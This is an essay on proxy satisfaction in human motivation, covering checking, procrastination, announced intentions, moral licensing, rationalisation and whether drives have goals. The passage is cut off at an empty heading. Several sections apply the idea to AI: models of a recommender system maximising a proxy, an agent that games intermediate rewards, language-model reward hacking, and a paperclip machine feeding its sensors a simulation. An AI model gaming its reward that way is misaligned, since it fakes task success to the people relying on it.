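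In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) asked healthy volunteers to operate and check the rings of a gas stove on a computer screen. One group then checked the stove repeatedly, while the other repeatedly checked light bulbs. At the end, everyone checked the stove once more and answered questions about that last check. The two groups remembered it about equally accurately, but those who had kept checking the stove had a vaguer memory of it and trusted that memory less. Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006) found the same loss of confidence with a real stove.

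A likely reason is that people stop attending to the details of an action they have just repeated many times, so their memory of the last check is hard to tell from their memories of the others. They then feel unsure, which gives them a reason to check again. The experiments show that repeated checking reduces the certainty it is meant to provide. They do not explain why anyone starts to check, because the volunteers did not have the disorder.

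### Holding on to the trolley

A *safety behaviour* is something a person does to prevent a feared but unlikely disaster. For example, a man who is afraid of fainting in supermarkets grips his trolley whenever he feels dizzy. We can tell he is trying to avoid fainting because he grips hardest when he feels most at risk and doesn't bother at home. He would not have fainted anyway, but because he never faints while gripping the trolley, he believes it saved him. He can make a hundred visits without fainting and learn nothing about whether supermarkets are dangerous, because he expected not to faint as long as he held on.

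Lovibond and colleagues produced this effect in the laboratory in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009). Volunteers learned that certain signals came before an electric shock and that pressing a button could cancel it. The experimenters then stopped giving shocks after one of the signals. Volunteers who had no button during this stage soon stopped expecting a shock. Those who could still press it believed the button was preventing the shocks, and when the experimenters took it away, they still expected one. Their mistake was reasonable, since the button had worked earlier. The man in the supermarket has less reason to think he needs the trolley, but he too would have to let go of it to find out that he doesn't.

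### Putting it off until tomorrow

A student who tidies his room instead of starting an essay might have no interest in the essay, or he might be trying to escape the bad mood it puts him in. Tice, Bratslavsky and Baumeister (2001) distinguished these explanations in *Emotional Distress Regulation Takes Precedence Over Impulse Control*. They put some volunteers in a bad mood, then gave everyone time to practise for a test, with amusing things to do nearby. The unhappy volunteers wasted more of the practice time than the others, unless the experimenters had convinced them that nothing could change their mood for the moment. The amusements were just as enjoyable in either case, so the unhappy volunteers must have been using them to feel better.

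In another study, Tice and Baumeister (1997) followed students through a course and compared procrastinators with other students. Early in the term the procrastinators reported less stress and fewer symptoms of illness. Near the deadlines they reported more of both, and the later harm was greater than the earlier benefit. They also got lower marks. Procrastinators may differ from other students in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that delay caused the extra stress. But if it did, putting off the essay was a poor strategy over the whole term, even for the part of the student that only wanted to feel better.

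## How can a stand-in for the goal satisfy the drive?

A pigeon that loses its grain by pecking is still hungry afterwards, but a student who tidies his room instead of writing his essay for an hour or two feels better and has no urge to return to his desk. This is *proxy satisfaction*, in which someone obtains a stand-in for the goal and the drive subsides, although the goal is no nearer. It is harder to correct than a drive that stays unsatisfied, because the person no longer feels that anything is missing.

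### Acting on a signal

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that any system with a complicated goal has to work through proxies, because it usually cannot observe the goal directly or foresee all the consequences of its actions, and because it needs a single scale on which to rank its options. For example, the body needs adequate nutrition over weeks and months, but no sense organ detects that. The tongue detects sweetness at once, and in most natural foods sweetness comes with energy, but an artificially sweetened drink provides the taste without the energy.

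The dead rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials wanted fewer rats and paid a bounty for each tail. Residents cut off tails and let the rats go, and some people bred rats for the money. These people cheated deliberately, but John and colleagues argue that proxies fail in the same way when nobody intends to cheat. A proxy will fail if it is rewarded and can be raised without reaching the goal, because trial and error will sooner or later find the easiest way to do that.

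Suppose a student's motivational system learns from the feeling of having been productive. Three hours of work on an essay raises the feeling by 5 points, and half an hour of colour-coding his notes raises it by 3. That is about 1.7 points an hour for the essay and 6 for the notes, so he will come to prefer colour-coding even if he isn't lazy and does care about the essay. Sotala's long hours at his desk may have had a similar appeal, if they made him feel he was becoming useful.

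The pressure towards easy substitutes does not always lead an agent away from its goal. Someone who drank only diet drinks would soon be hungry again, because the body has signals of its need for energy besides taste. John and colleagues also point out that some proxies are causally tied to their goals and so are hard to fake, and that people often restrain their own impulses.

### Raising the signal without the outcome

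Addictive drugs are the main example that John and colleagues take from neuroscience. Dopamine, a signalling chemical, is one of the brain's proxies for value, and it relates more to wanting things than to enjoying them. A burst of dopamine normally follows an unexpected reward and strengthens the neural connections that led to the reward. Many drugs cause the burst directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them. It also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and finds everything else less worthwhile.

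Here the signal is clearly separated from its goal, but the satisfaction is imperfect because the craving soon returns. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on the article, points out that drugs and sensible habits work through the same reward process, so we cannot tell from the reward alone which is the failure. He suggests that a proxy has hijacked someone only if it produces a temporary preference, as when a drinker wants whisky at nine in the evening but not on the mornings before and after. We could tell a stable preference from an ordinary goal only if it eventually reduced evolutionary fitness.

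Ainslie's test works for the drinker, but it would miss some failures. The man who grips his supermarket trolley for fear of fainting may go on wanting to do so for years, so his preference is stable even though the grip is useless.

### Avoiding the test

A person can also keep a signal high by avoiding anything that might lower it. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a January 2026 post written during a research training programme, describes an imaginary Alice who wants to be successful. She avoids applying to a prestigious university, because a rejection would make her feel less successful, and applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her.

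Suppose a place at the prestigious university is worth 10 to her and a place at the safe one is worth 6. She has a 30 per cent chance at the first and can apply to both. Applying to both is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 on average, against 6 for applying only to the safe one. But if a rejection would take 3 points off her feeling of success, that feeling averages only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 when she applies to both. The feeling therefore misleads her into applying only to the safe university and never finding out whether the other would have accepted her.

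If Alice wanted only to avoid rejection, that would explain why she didn't apply to the prestigious university, but not why she feels successful. If the university offered her a place without her applying and she was delighted, she must have wanted the place all along and been avoiding only the news that she couldn't have it.

Beliefs are especially easy to protect in this way. Ainslie argues that a belief can be rewarding entirely within a person's imagination, and gives the example of someone who believes that a picture they bought is by Matisse. The owner can enjoy this belief as long as no expert examines the canvas. Ainslie adds that such a belief may become a goal in its own right. An owner who turns down a free examination probably values the belief more than owning a Matisse.

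### Not stopping to think

Instead of finishing his tax return, a man watches one episode of a series after another. Unlike Alice, he already knows the bad news. If he thought about his evening for five seconds, he would see that he was wasting it and feel bad. But following a story takes up the kind of attention he would need for that thought, so he doesn't feel bad while he watches. The relief makes him more likely to start the next episode, and each episode gives him more to feel bad about when he stops.

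This is *evaluation avoidance*, in which a person escapes a painful judgement by staying in a state of mind where he does not make it. Unlike a drug, the series need not be very enjoyable, only better than thinking about the tax return. His standards are sound, since he would judge the evening correctly if he judged it. A cleaning robot that lost points each time it inspected a dirty floor could similarly avoid inspections by checking its detergent over and over.

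The idea comes from introspection, and experiments support it only indirectly. The unhappy volunteers in Tice and colleagues' study used amusements to manage a feeling, but the amusements may have cheered them up without keeping them from thinking. One could test the idea by interrupting people in the middle of a series to ask how their evening is going. People enjoying themselves should answer easily, while those avoiding a judgement should feel worse when asked and be eager to get back to the screen.

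### Announcing an intention

The best-known experiments on proxy satisfaction in people concern ambitions such as becoming a lawyer. According to Wicklund and Gollwitzer's theory of *symbolic self-completion* (1982), people with such an ambition collect symbols of the identity they want, including skills, equipment and flattering descriptions of themselves. Someone who lacks one symbol feels incomplete and looks for another. A symbol is more satisfying when other people notice it.

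In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) reasoned that an intention could itself be a symbol. A law student who tells people she will read law journals might then feel enough like a lawyer to read fewer of them. In three experiments, students at German universities wrote down or rated an intention to study. The experimenter either looked at their answers or gave them reason to think nobody would.

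| Students | Measure | Intention noticed | Intention ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 in psychology | Days in the next week on which they acted on it | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 30 in law | Minutes spent on practice cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| 29 aspiring clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a therapy video | 29.5 | 34.2 |

The third experiment also included students who wanted to go into other branches of psychology, and it made no difference to them whether the experimenter had noticed their intention. Among the aspiring clinicians, it made a difference only to those with a strong commitment, who watched for 28 minutes if their intention was noticed and 39 if not. This fits the theory, because a symbol of an identity should satisfy only people who want the identity. If being noticed had merely embarrassed or distracted the students, it should have affected the others too.

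A fourth experiment directly measured how much 24 law students felt like jurists. Some first read their intentions aloud to a small group, while the rest rated pictures of landscapes. Everyone then marked a point on a line below five pictures of a judge, arranged from smallest to largest. Those who had read their intentions aloud placed themselves closer to the largest picture, at 4.2 compared with 3.1 for the others.

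The samples were small, and the result for strongly committed clinicians comes from about 13 people. The psychology students in the first experiment reported their own behaviour. In the fourth experiment, one group had just been talking about careers in law while the other had been looking at landscapes, and talking about law might make anyone feel more like a lawyer, even with no one listening. No experiment measured both the feeling and the later work in the same students, so the link between them is inferred.

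Howard Klein and his co-authors took a more favourable view of telling people about goals in *When goals are known* (2020). Across four studies, people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status than they did, apparently because they cared how that person would judge them. According to Florida Tech's *Goals & Audience*, the studies had 890 participants, over five times as many as the 2009 experiments. Klein told Medical Xpress (2019) that popular advice about sharing goals oversimplified a single journal article, whose results ran counter to most research in the field.

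Both findings could be true. The experimenter in 2009 glanced at a page and gave no sign of checking later whether the students kept to it, so they got recognition without being tested. A respected supervisor who hears about a goal, however, may well ask about it next month. If this explanation is right, announcing a goal reduces effort when nobody will follow up. An experiment could test this by having the same listener promise to follow up with some participants but not others.

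Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested, citing a 2008 study by Koo and Fishbach, that people might avoid the effect by treating a step as a sign of their commitment rather than as progress. FORRT's *Dynamics of self-regulation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, and the attempt failed.

### Feeling like a good person

*Moral licensing* would be the same mechanism applied to virtue. People who have just done something good, or merely thought about their own goodness, are said to behave worse afterwards because they already feel they are good enough. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, found that people gave less to charity after writing about themselves in flattering words.

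The evidence has not held up well. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken and colleagues, 2014) repeated this work with 105 students, 150 students and 940 people online, and found no licensing in any sample. A year later, Blanken and two co-authors combined 91 licensing studies of various kinds and found a modest average effect. But researchers publish successful experiments more readily than failures, and when Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, one method gave a smaller effect and another gave none. Writing a few kind words about oneself probably doesn't satisfy the wish to be good. Doing a good deed might, but the effect is likely to be small.

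### How much can a proxy cost?

A student who colour-codes his notes instead of studying them loses an evening. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked how much someone can lose by pursuing a proxy without limit. They wrote about designers who give a machine an incomplete objective, but their mathematics applies to anything that pursues only part of what matters.

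In the model, the world has several attributes, and more of each is better. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Since C and D are hard to measure, the system maximises the proxy A + B.

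Suppose A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The table shows how the site changes as the system raises A and B together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, true utility rises with the proxy. After the midpoint, true utility falls as the proxy keeps rising. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86.

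The first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the set of states that resources allow and that are worth at least u, ignoring the lowest possible values for now, to be *compact*. This means roughly that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. A compact set must contain a state with the highest proxy score in the set. From there, the system can still raise the proxy by giving up some of a neglected attribute, so the states with the highest proxy scores overall lie outside the set, where utility is below u. The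 same reasoning works for every u, however low, provided that the neglected attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, they prove that if the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy need not do unlimited damage.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects to this condition using a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, where true utility is x + y and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Someone who maximises only the proxy, happiness, ends with x at about 4.25 and y at its minimum of 0. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if x and y both started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. The condition holds in both cases, so it does not show that pursuing the proxy makes things worse. The damage also depends on how low beauty can go. If it could fall to −5, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would be about −0.7.

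Neth also finds the condition too strict, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible level. We could put the utilities in this example on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. Maximising happiness alone would still be a mistake for someone who started with 3 of each, but the condition would no longer hold.

He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some neglected feature is above its minimum now and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. By the first theorem, pursuing the proxy far enough must then leave things worse than they were at the start. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but we can check whether it holds. For the overworked student, the neglected feature could be sleep. He sleeps a little now, and a life with no sleep would be worse than his present one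 however many courses he took.

These results describe the long run without specifying how soon it arrives, so a proxy may serve well for years. Neth's most practical suggestion is to pursue one until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. That requires being able to judge whether things are getting worse. Alice avoids the news she would need to make that judgement, and the man with the tax return avoids making it.

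A proxy can also do harm by adding a reward that the true goal doesn't include. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that gets a small reward for reaching a useful step on the way to its goal. In the main example, reaching the goal brings a reward of M followed by a long stretch with no reward, while staying at the intermediate step brings M/20 each move. If M is 100 and the whole trip takes 50 moves, going for the goal earns an average of 2 per move and staying put earns 5. The agent therefore never finishes, even though the proxy reward for the goal is twenty times the reward for the step. A student who enjoys being about to write a novel could keep putting off the writing for similar reasons.

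### Preferences that check one another

People have so many easy ways to feel successful that it is surprising they achieve as much as they do. The post about Alice calls these shortcuts *reward-hacking*, a term from AI research for scoring well without doing the task, as language models sometimes do. The post describes a hypothetical machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, but which gets information about the world only through its sensors. The machine could connect its sensors to a simulator that shows endless paperclips. Why don't people do the equivalent?

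One answer comes from *active inference*, a theory in which an agent acts to make its observations match built-in expectations, such as that its body will be warm. These expectations function as preferences, and evolution has kept the ones that help animals survive. According to the post, this answer is insufficient because the theory treats people's preferences as settled, when people are often unsure what they want. A commenter thought this criticism unfair because the theory treats only the deepest preferences, such as those about body temperature, as settled.

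The post's hypothesis is that inner conflict protects people from pursuing a proxy at the expense of the original goal. Suppose Alice feels slightly guilty about not applying to the prestigious university, because a friend might think less of her. She now has two preferences, one for feeling successful and one for seeming successful to her friend. In one version of the idea, she acts sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, depending on how much she identifies with each. If she follows the second preference 40% of the time, her prospects in the earlier example rise from 6 to 0.4 × 7.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.48. Her behaviour looks inconsistent, but it serves her original goal better than always following the first preference would.

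But guilt is also a feeling, and Alice could easily get rid of it by telling her friend that she had applied. Two proxies protect her only if the easy way to satisfy one does not satisfy the other. Neth makes the related point that several measures used at once can all miss the same thing. Having parts with their own aims is also risky. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem that only tries to make money. The subsystem may suggest plans that seem merely profitable but would ruin the world. The post accepts that a part could gain influence by exaggerating, and it presents its hypothesis as still to be formalised and tested.

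One commenter thought the whole explanation unnecessary, arguing that people trick themselves quite a lot, and that when they don't, it is because they care about "doing the real thing". The post's author agreed that self-deception is the default but said the puzzle was why people do not carry it to the point of death. The author also asked what "the real thing" could mean for an agent that has access only to its own internal states. The answer was that people value, for its own sake, keeping their internal measures fairly close to what those measures are supposed to represent.

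The objection is probably right that many people want the real thing. Plenty of buyers would pay an expert to examine their Matisse, even though the examination can only spoil a pleasant belief. But this wish has to act through some internal signal, such as a feeling of being honest with oneself, and a person can have that feeling without checking anything. The wish protects people when it leads them to check evidence they do not control. It may then be one more preference in the conflict the post describes, and an especially useful one, because it can expose the tricks that satisfy the others.

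## Is there a goal behind the behaviour, or only a habit?

Alice's guilt about not applying to the prestigious university may be a preference that acts as a check on her other preferences, or only a feeling she learned to have. A sufficiently charitable observer can find a sensible goal behind anything, so it is easy to credit the guilt with a purpose. If a man's fear stops him from phoning the dentist, the observer can say it is protecting him from pain. If it makes him phone, the observer can say it is protecting his teeth. If he feels no fear at all, the observer can say some part of him is protecting him from worry. We learn nothing about the man from an explanation that fits every case.

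The explanation that an agent is pursuing a goal badly has the same weakness if the observer is free to assume any amount of incompetence. A claim about the agent's goal is informative about the agent only if it could turn out to be false.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the image contains enough blue. Anyone watching would say its goal is to destroy blue objects. Then it enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot shoots at the hologram on every visit and never at the projector. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue to the camera, the robot does not resist, and it then shoots at yellow things.

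Giving the robot a human-level intelligence that understands holograms does not change its behaviour, because the intelligence does not control the laser. It may decide from watching itself that it is trying to eliminate blue, and feel ashamed when it shoots at yellow. When the robot asks for advice, one adviser says that it really wants status, and another says that it contains two agents, which could agree to minimise blue one day and yellow the next. Alexander thinks each adviser is partly right, but that the basic mistake is to assume the robot has a goal at all. The robot only carries out its program, though its makers may have had the goal of killing terrorists in blue uniforms.

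A commenter offered a more exact definition, in which an outcome is the goal of an action to the extent that we can explain the action by how the outcome depends on it. The robot would fire whether or not firing removed any blue, so removing blue does not explain the shot. The same reasoning counts against the idea that the robot wants to *see* less blue. Another commenter noted that a capable robot with that goal would turn the laser on its own camera.

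### Offering a direct route

Alexander soon extended the argument to people. When he is on a diet and there is a cookie in front of him, he feels an urge to eat it. But if there were no cookie, only a button that would teleport one into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would gladly press a button that removed the urge. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him, he would not be angry later about missing it. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one, refuse to press one that removed the wish, and be angry if a distraction made him miss the application deadline.

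Alexander concluded that unconscious drives have tendencies but not preferences. Bargaining with one would be like offering a tornado some empty villages to destroy in exchange for sparing the inhabited ones. A tornado destroys villages only because the weather moves it through them.

The red button suggests a test. We name the outcome that the behaviour is supposed to be for, offer the agent an easier way to get that outcome, and see whether the agent switches to it. Outcome devaluation, the test with the rat and the lever, instead changes how much the agent wants the outcome.

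The result depends on naming the right outcome. The red button puts a cookie in Alexander's stomach without his tasting it, so a drive to taste cookies would give him no reason to press it either. The agent must also be able to recognise the route to that outcome and take it, which Hershberger's hungry chicks mostly failed to do. Whatever produces Alexander's urge may be just as unable to understand what the button does.

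The green button, which would remove a drive, tests whether the person is glad to have it. One commenter who would not give up his wish for peace on earth said he would happily press a button to stop wanting heroin. Someone else asked why addicts then find it so hard to enter rehab, which is roughly a slow green button. He was told that rehab means a long unpleasant time without the drug, while the benefits come later. That is a fair answer, but it also means that real green buttons are rare. A drive can also be unwelcome one day and welcome the next. Before a job interview, one reader wanted to be rid of his urge to browse a website, but he had no objection to it afterwards.

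### The pigeon, the checker and the student

The pigeons could get grain simply by not pecking, but many pecked anyway. The peck therefore counts as a tendency, like the robot's firing, although the hungry bird certainly has food as a goal.

The evidence for a goal is stronger in the compulsive checker. In Lopatka and Rachman's experiment, handing over responsibility gave checkers a direct way to avoid being at fault, and it weakened their urge to check. A further test would be to fit a valve that shuts off the gas automatically. If a man trusts the valve and stops going back to the kitchen, he wanted safety. If he trusts it and still goes back, the checking has probably become a habit, or it had a different purpose.

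Most people who compulsively check the gas would presumably press a green button to be rid of the urge, provided they were sure the gas was off. The urge is unwelcome to them, but it is still directed at an outcome. Alexander treats the two buttons as evidence for the same conclusion, but they can support opposite conclusions, as they do here, so someone's wish to be free of a drive does not show that the drive has no goal.

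For the overworked student, the direct route depends on which goal we suspect. If he wants to learn, he should welcome a shorter course that teaches the same things. If he wants admiration, he should lose interest in the extra hours once he has won a well-known prize. Sotala's relief at the thought of easier courses looks like the relief of someone taking a direct route. Guilt about resting that outlasts the final exam fails the test, so we may find a goal behind a student's choice of courses but only a habit behind his guilt.

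### Wishes and settings

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019), Sotala defended a form of therapy in which people talk to their own parts. The therapy relies on *positive intention*, the assumption that every part is trying to do something good for the person. PJ Eby, whose view of the student as a successful status-seeker opened Sotala's earlier essay, criticised the approach in the comments.

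Eby complained that explaining behaviour by parts turns verbs into nouns. When a person puts things off, we say that he "has" procrastination, as if it were a disease, and then that a procrastinating part of him is trying to achieve something. This doesn't make the behaviour simpler to explain, because the part needs explaining as much as the person did. We can also explain any behaviour by supposing a part that wants it, so the explanation rules nothing out.

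Eby compared such a part to a thermostat. If we say that the thermostat "wants" the room to be warm, we will expect it to be more flexible than it is. Suppose a lamp underneath is heating the sensor while the room stays cold. We will find the lamp if we inspect the wall and the wiring, but we may never look for it if we are thinking about the thermostat's wishes. Similarly, a programmer fixing a program has to forget what it is supposed to do and watch what it actually does. Eby looks for the learned rule that connects a situation to a feeling, so that he can change the rule.

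He also argued from economy. Suppose a person has ten sensitive subjects and five ways of reacting to them, such as fleeing or giving in. A separate part for each combination would require fifty parts. Ten learned triggers and five shared reactions would produce the same behaviour with fifteen items.

Sotala conceded much of this, including that thinking of parts as little persons can mislead people. But he thought that Eby's rules mostly described how a part works. "A part watches for threats and reacts to them" and "a stored record of past threats triggers a reaction" could describe the same fact at two levels of detail, much as biologists say that evolution selects a trait without believing that evolution chooses anything. He also found it more useful to talk about parts. Thinking of his bad habits as parts with reasons led him to check whether they had noticed something he had missed,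 whereas he wanted to rewrite them all when he thought of them as faulty rules.

Another participant had seen this happen at workshops. People came wanting tools to force themselves to work harder, but when he asked them to suppose that their reluctance was right, some realised that they hated their jobs. Eby replied that he would find this out by asking what happens when they imagine working harder, and that the reluctance sometimes has no wisdom behind it. For example, a person feels bad about not having done a task, so they avoid thinking about it and therefore don't do it.

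The thermostat has a goal in a modest sense, because its behaviour is organised to reach a certain temperature. If someone lights a fire in the room, it switches the boiler off, which the blue-shooting robot would never do. Eby is right that nobody can reason with it, and that repairing it means finding the lamp or the setting. But positive intention also requires the goal to be good for the person. A thermostat that the last tenant set to twelve degrees has a goal and pursues it competently, but it leaves the new tenant cold.

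### What a goal predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can justifiably attribute goals to a system without finding a wish inside it. When we take what he called the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is the only practical way to play against a chess computer, since nobody can trace its circuits during a game. For Dennett, any system we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

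Dennett's standard stops a charitable observer from attributing goals that predict nothing new. He considered a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. The description fits, but it predicts only that the lectern will not move, which we already knew. Similarly, "the fear is protecting him" explains nothing if it predicts only the fear we have already seen. It becomes useful if it also predicts that the fear will fade when the danger does.

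Dennett also explained what we would miss by leaving goals out. He imagined Martians who could use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered some shares. They would not see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, such as by telephone or letter, with the same effect on the market. A goal is what those different movements have in common. The direct-route test is therefore informative, since it checks whether a new movement is aimed at the same outcome.

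Alexander accepts much of this. He predicts the computer's moves in the strategy game Civilization by supposing it wants to win, so he does not leave a border city undefended. He objects only that such predictions fail in unfamiliar conditions, as they do for the robot in the room with the hologram. One reader replied that if goals are only a convenient way of speaking, then beliefs are too, including the belief that the robot has no goals.

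Dennett's method has trouble with poor optimisers, though, because it assumes that the system does what it ought to. Someone who knows only that a pigeon wants food would predict that it will soon stop pecking the light. To predict that it will keep pecking, we need to reason from how the bird is built, which Dennett called taking the *design stance*. The goal and the mechanism are then parts of one explanation, and leaving out either makes the predictions worse.

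### What a habit is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan based purpose on history instead of prediction. On her account, a thing's *function* is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though very few ever do it, because the few that did are the reason sperm exist today. A function therefore requires some past successes, but they can be rare, and the thing that has the function may never perform it.

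In this sense, the pigeon's peck is for getting food, even in an experiment where pecking makes the bird lose its grain. Learning can also supply the history that gives a trait its function. If a student's guilt has lasted because it once got him back to his desk and so kept him out of trouble, then its function is to get him to work, even on a Sunday when he is too tired to read.

Millikan's account of functions answers the objection that if a behaviour never reaches a goal, the observer must have invented the goal. It also requires evidence rather than charitable interpretation, since someone who says that a fear is for avoiding humiliation must be able to point to occasions when it did so. But a function in Millikan's sense need not be a wish or benefit the person. The blue-shooting robot's laser has a function because its makers gave it one, but the robot has no wish to fulfil it. Likewise,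 a drive may exist because it helped our ancestors have children, whether or not it benefits the person who has it now.

### Reasons that come afterwards

Even if some behaviour is only an instinct or a habit, looking for the reason behind it might still be worthwhile. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defends *rationalisation*, in which a person acts, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and adopts them. For example, a baby draws back from a steep drop by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If it later decides that it moved because it believed heights were dangerous, it will be wrong about why it moved but will have gained a true belief about heights.

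In symbols, let f be a process that turns an aim and the facts of the environment into behaviour. Natural selection works roughly like this:

f(fitness, facts) = behaviour

Someone who rationalises runs the process backwards, but as if reasoning had produced the behaviour:

f⁻¹(behaviour) = (desires, beliefs)

The observer has the wrong model of how the agent chooses its actions, which usually leads to wrong conclusions about what the agent wants. Cushman argues that these conclusions can still be worth adopting, because selection and reasoning deal with the same world and, in his view, ultimately serve the same end.

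Instinctive behaviour can be evidence about the world even though no reasoning produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman instinctively recoils from 90 per cent of dangerous animals and 30 per cent of harmless ones, and believes that 20 per cent of unfamiliar animals are dangerous. If she finds herself stepping back from a new one, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 43 per cent. The information comes from the difference between the two recoil rates. If they were equal, the probability would stay at 20 per cent and any reason she found for stepping back would be worthless.

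The argument also applies to customs and habits. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain seafood because it is taboo, mostly without knowing that much of it is toxic. A woman who concludes from her own avoidance that the food is dangerous will also keep it from her baby. A tennis player who habitually runs to the net after serving may conclude that she does it to catch her opponent off balance, and then use that idea to plan other points. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions. They identify facts that would have made the action worth doing, which is different from explaining what caused it.

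He also expects people to discard a reaction that is plainly a mistake. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake need not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. So even on this generous view, anyone looking for a part's good reasons must accept that its reaction may be a mistake.

Many of the psychologists and philosophers who commented on the article doubted that rationalisation exists to improve reasoning. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that it protects reputations. People rationalise less when nobody is watching, which would be odd if the purpose were to learn from their own behaviour. In one experiment they cite, having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise and people in the United States less likely, matching what each culture approves of. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) suggested in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather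 than accuracy* that people who stick to their stated reasons are easier to predict, and so make better partners.

In his reply, Cushman separated self-serving rationalisation from the kind that improves reasoning, and accepted that the first is common. As an example of the second, he cited work on a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Some people see at once that the ball costs five cents, but need a moment to come up with the correct explanation.

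### Explaining a choice one never made

Experiments on *choice blindness* give us reason not to trust such explanations. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 per cent of these trials, and on no more than about a quarter if we count those who said so later. On the other trials they explained a choice they had not made, about as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

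People can also accept the reverse of a moral opinion they have just given. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues had 160 people fill in a questionnaire and secretly reversed the wording of two of their answers. When asked to explain their views, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own.

These results do not refute Cushman, who expects people to invent reasons. A swapped photograph contains no information about what someone likes, so explaining it could not reveal anything true about their preferences, just as nothing can be learned by explaining a recoil that is equally likely from any animal. But people could not tell by introspection that there was nothing to explain. They would presumably be no better at telling whether they had discovered or invented the reason they give for a habit.

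It is less clear whether people then adopt the reasons they invent. Cushman discusses a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, in which people believed they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, although the experimenters had assigned the choice at random. The participants then liked the "chosen" place more, but only by 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that a sensible person should learn little from such a strange choice, and would learn more from really feeling drawn to Greece while looking through a travel agent's brochures. That is plausible, but his theory still lacks a direct demonstration that people reason better after explaining their habits to themselves.

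In the therapy that Sotala defended, people ask a part of themselves what it wants. Alexander's *What Is Going On In IFS?* says they are expected to discover the answer, not make it up. A client looks inward for whatever is sabotaging her relationships, finds a snake called Sabby, and hears that Sabby has been protecting her from heartbreak since her last breakup. Given the experiments with the photographs, her sincerity and the detail of the story are weak evidence that it is true. The story would be better supported if she had been easy-going before that breakup, and if her urge to pick quarrels now faded with a partner she had good reason to trust.

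## How should an agent settle a conflict when one part is a poor strategist?

A person may have good evidence, not only from introspection, that one of their parts pursues a goal badly. Most advice on self-control is about stopping such a part. Wei Dai, who had told Sotala that his brain was seeking prestige incorrectly, thought it might be better to seek prestige properly. In the discussion of *The curse of identity*, he suggested that people consciously pursue both prestige and saving the world, along with anything else they unconsciously want, such as leisure. He suspected that fighting the wish for prestige "will not end well" without some powerful new technology for changing one's own motives.

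### Teaching the drive for status to gain status

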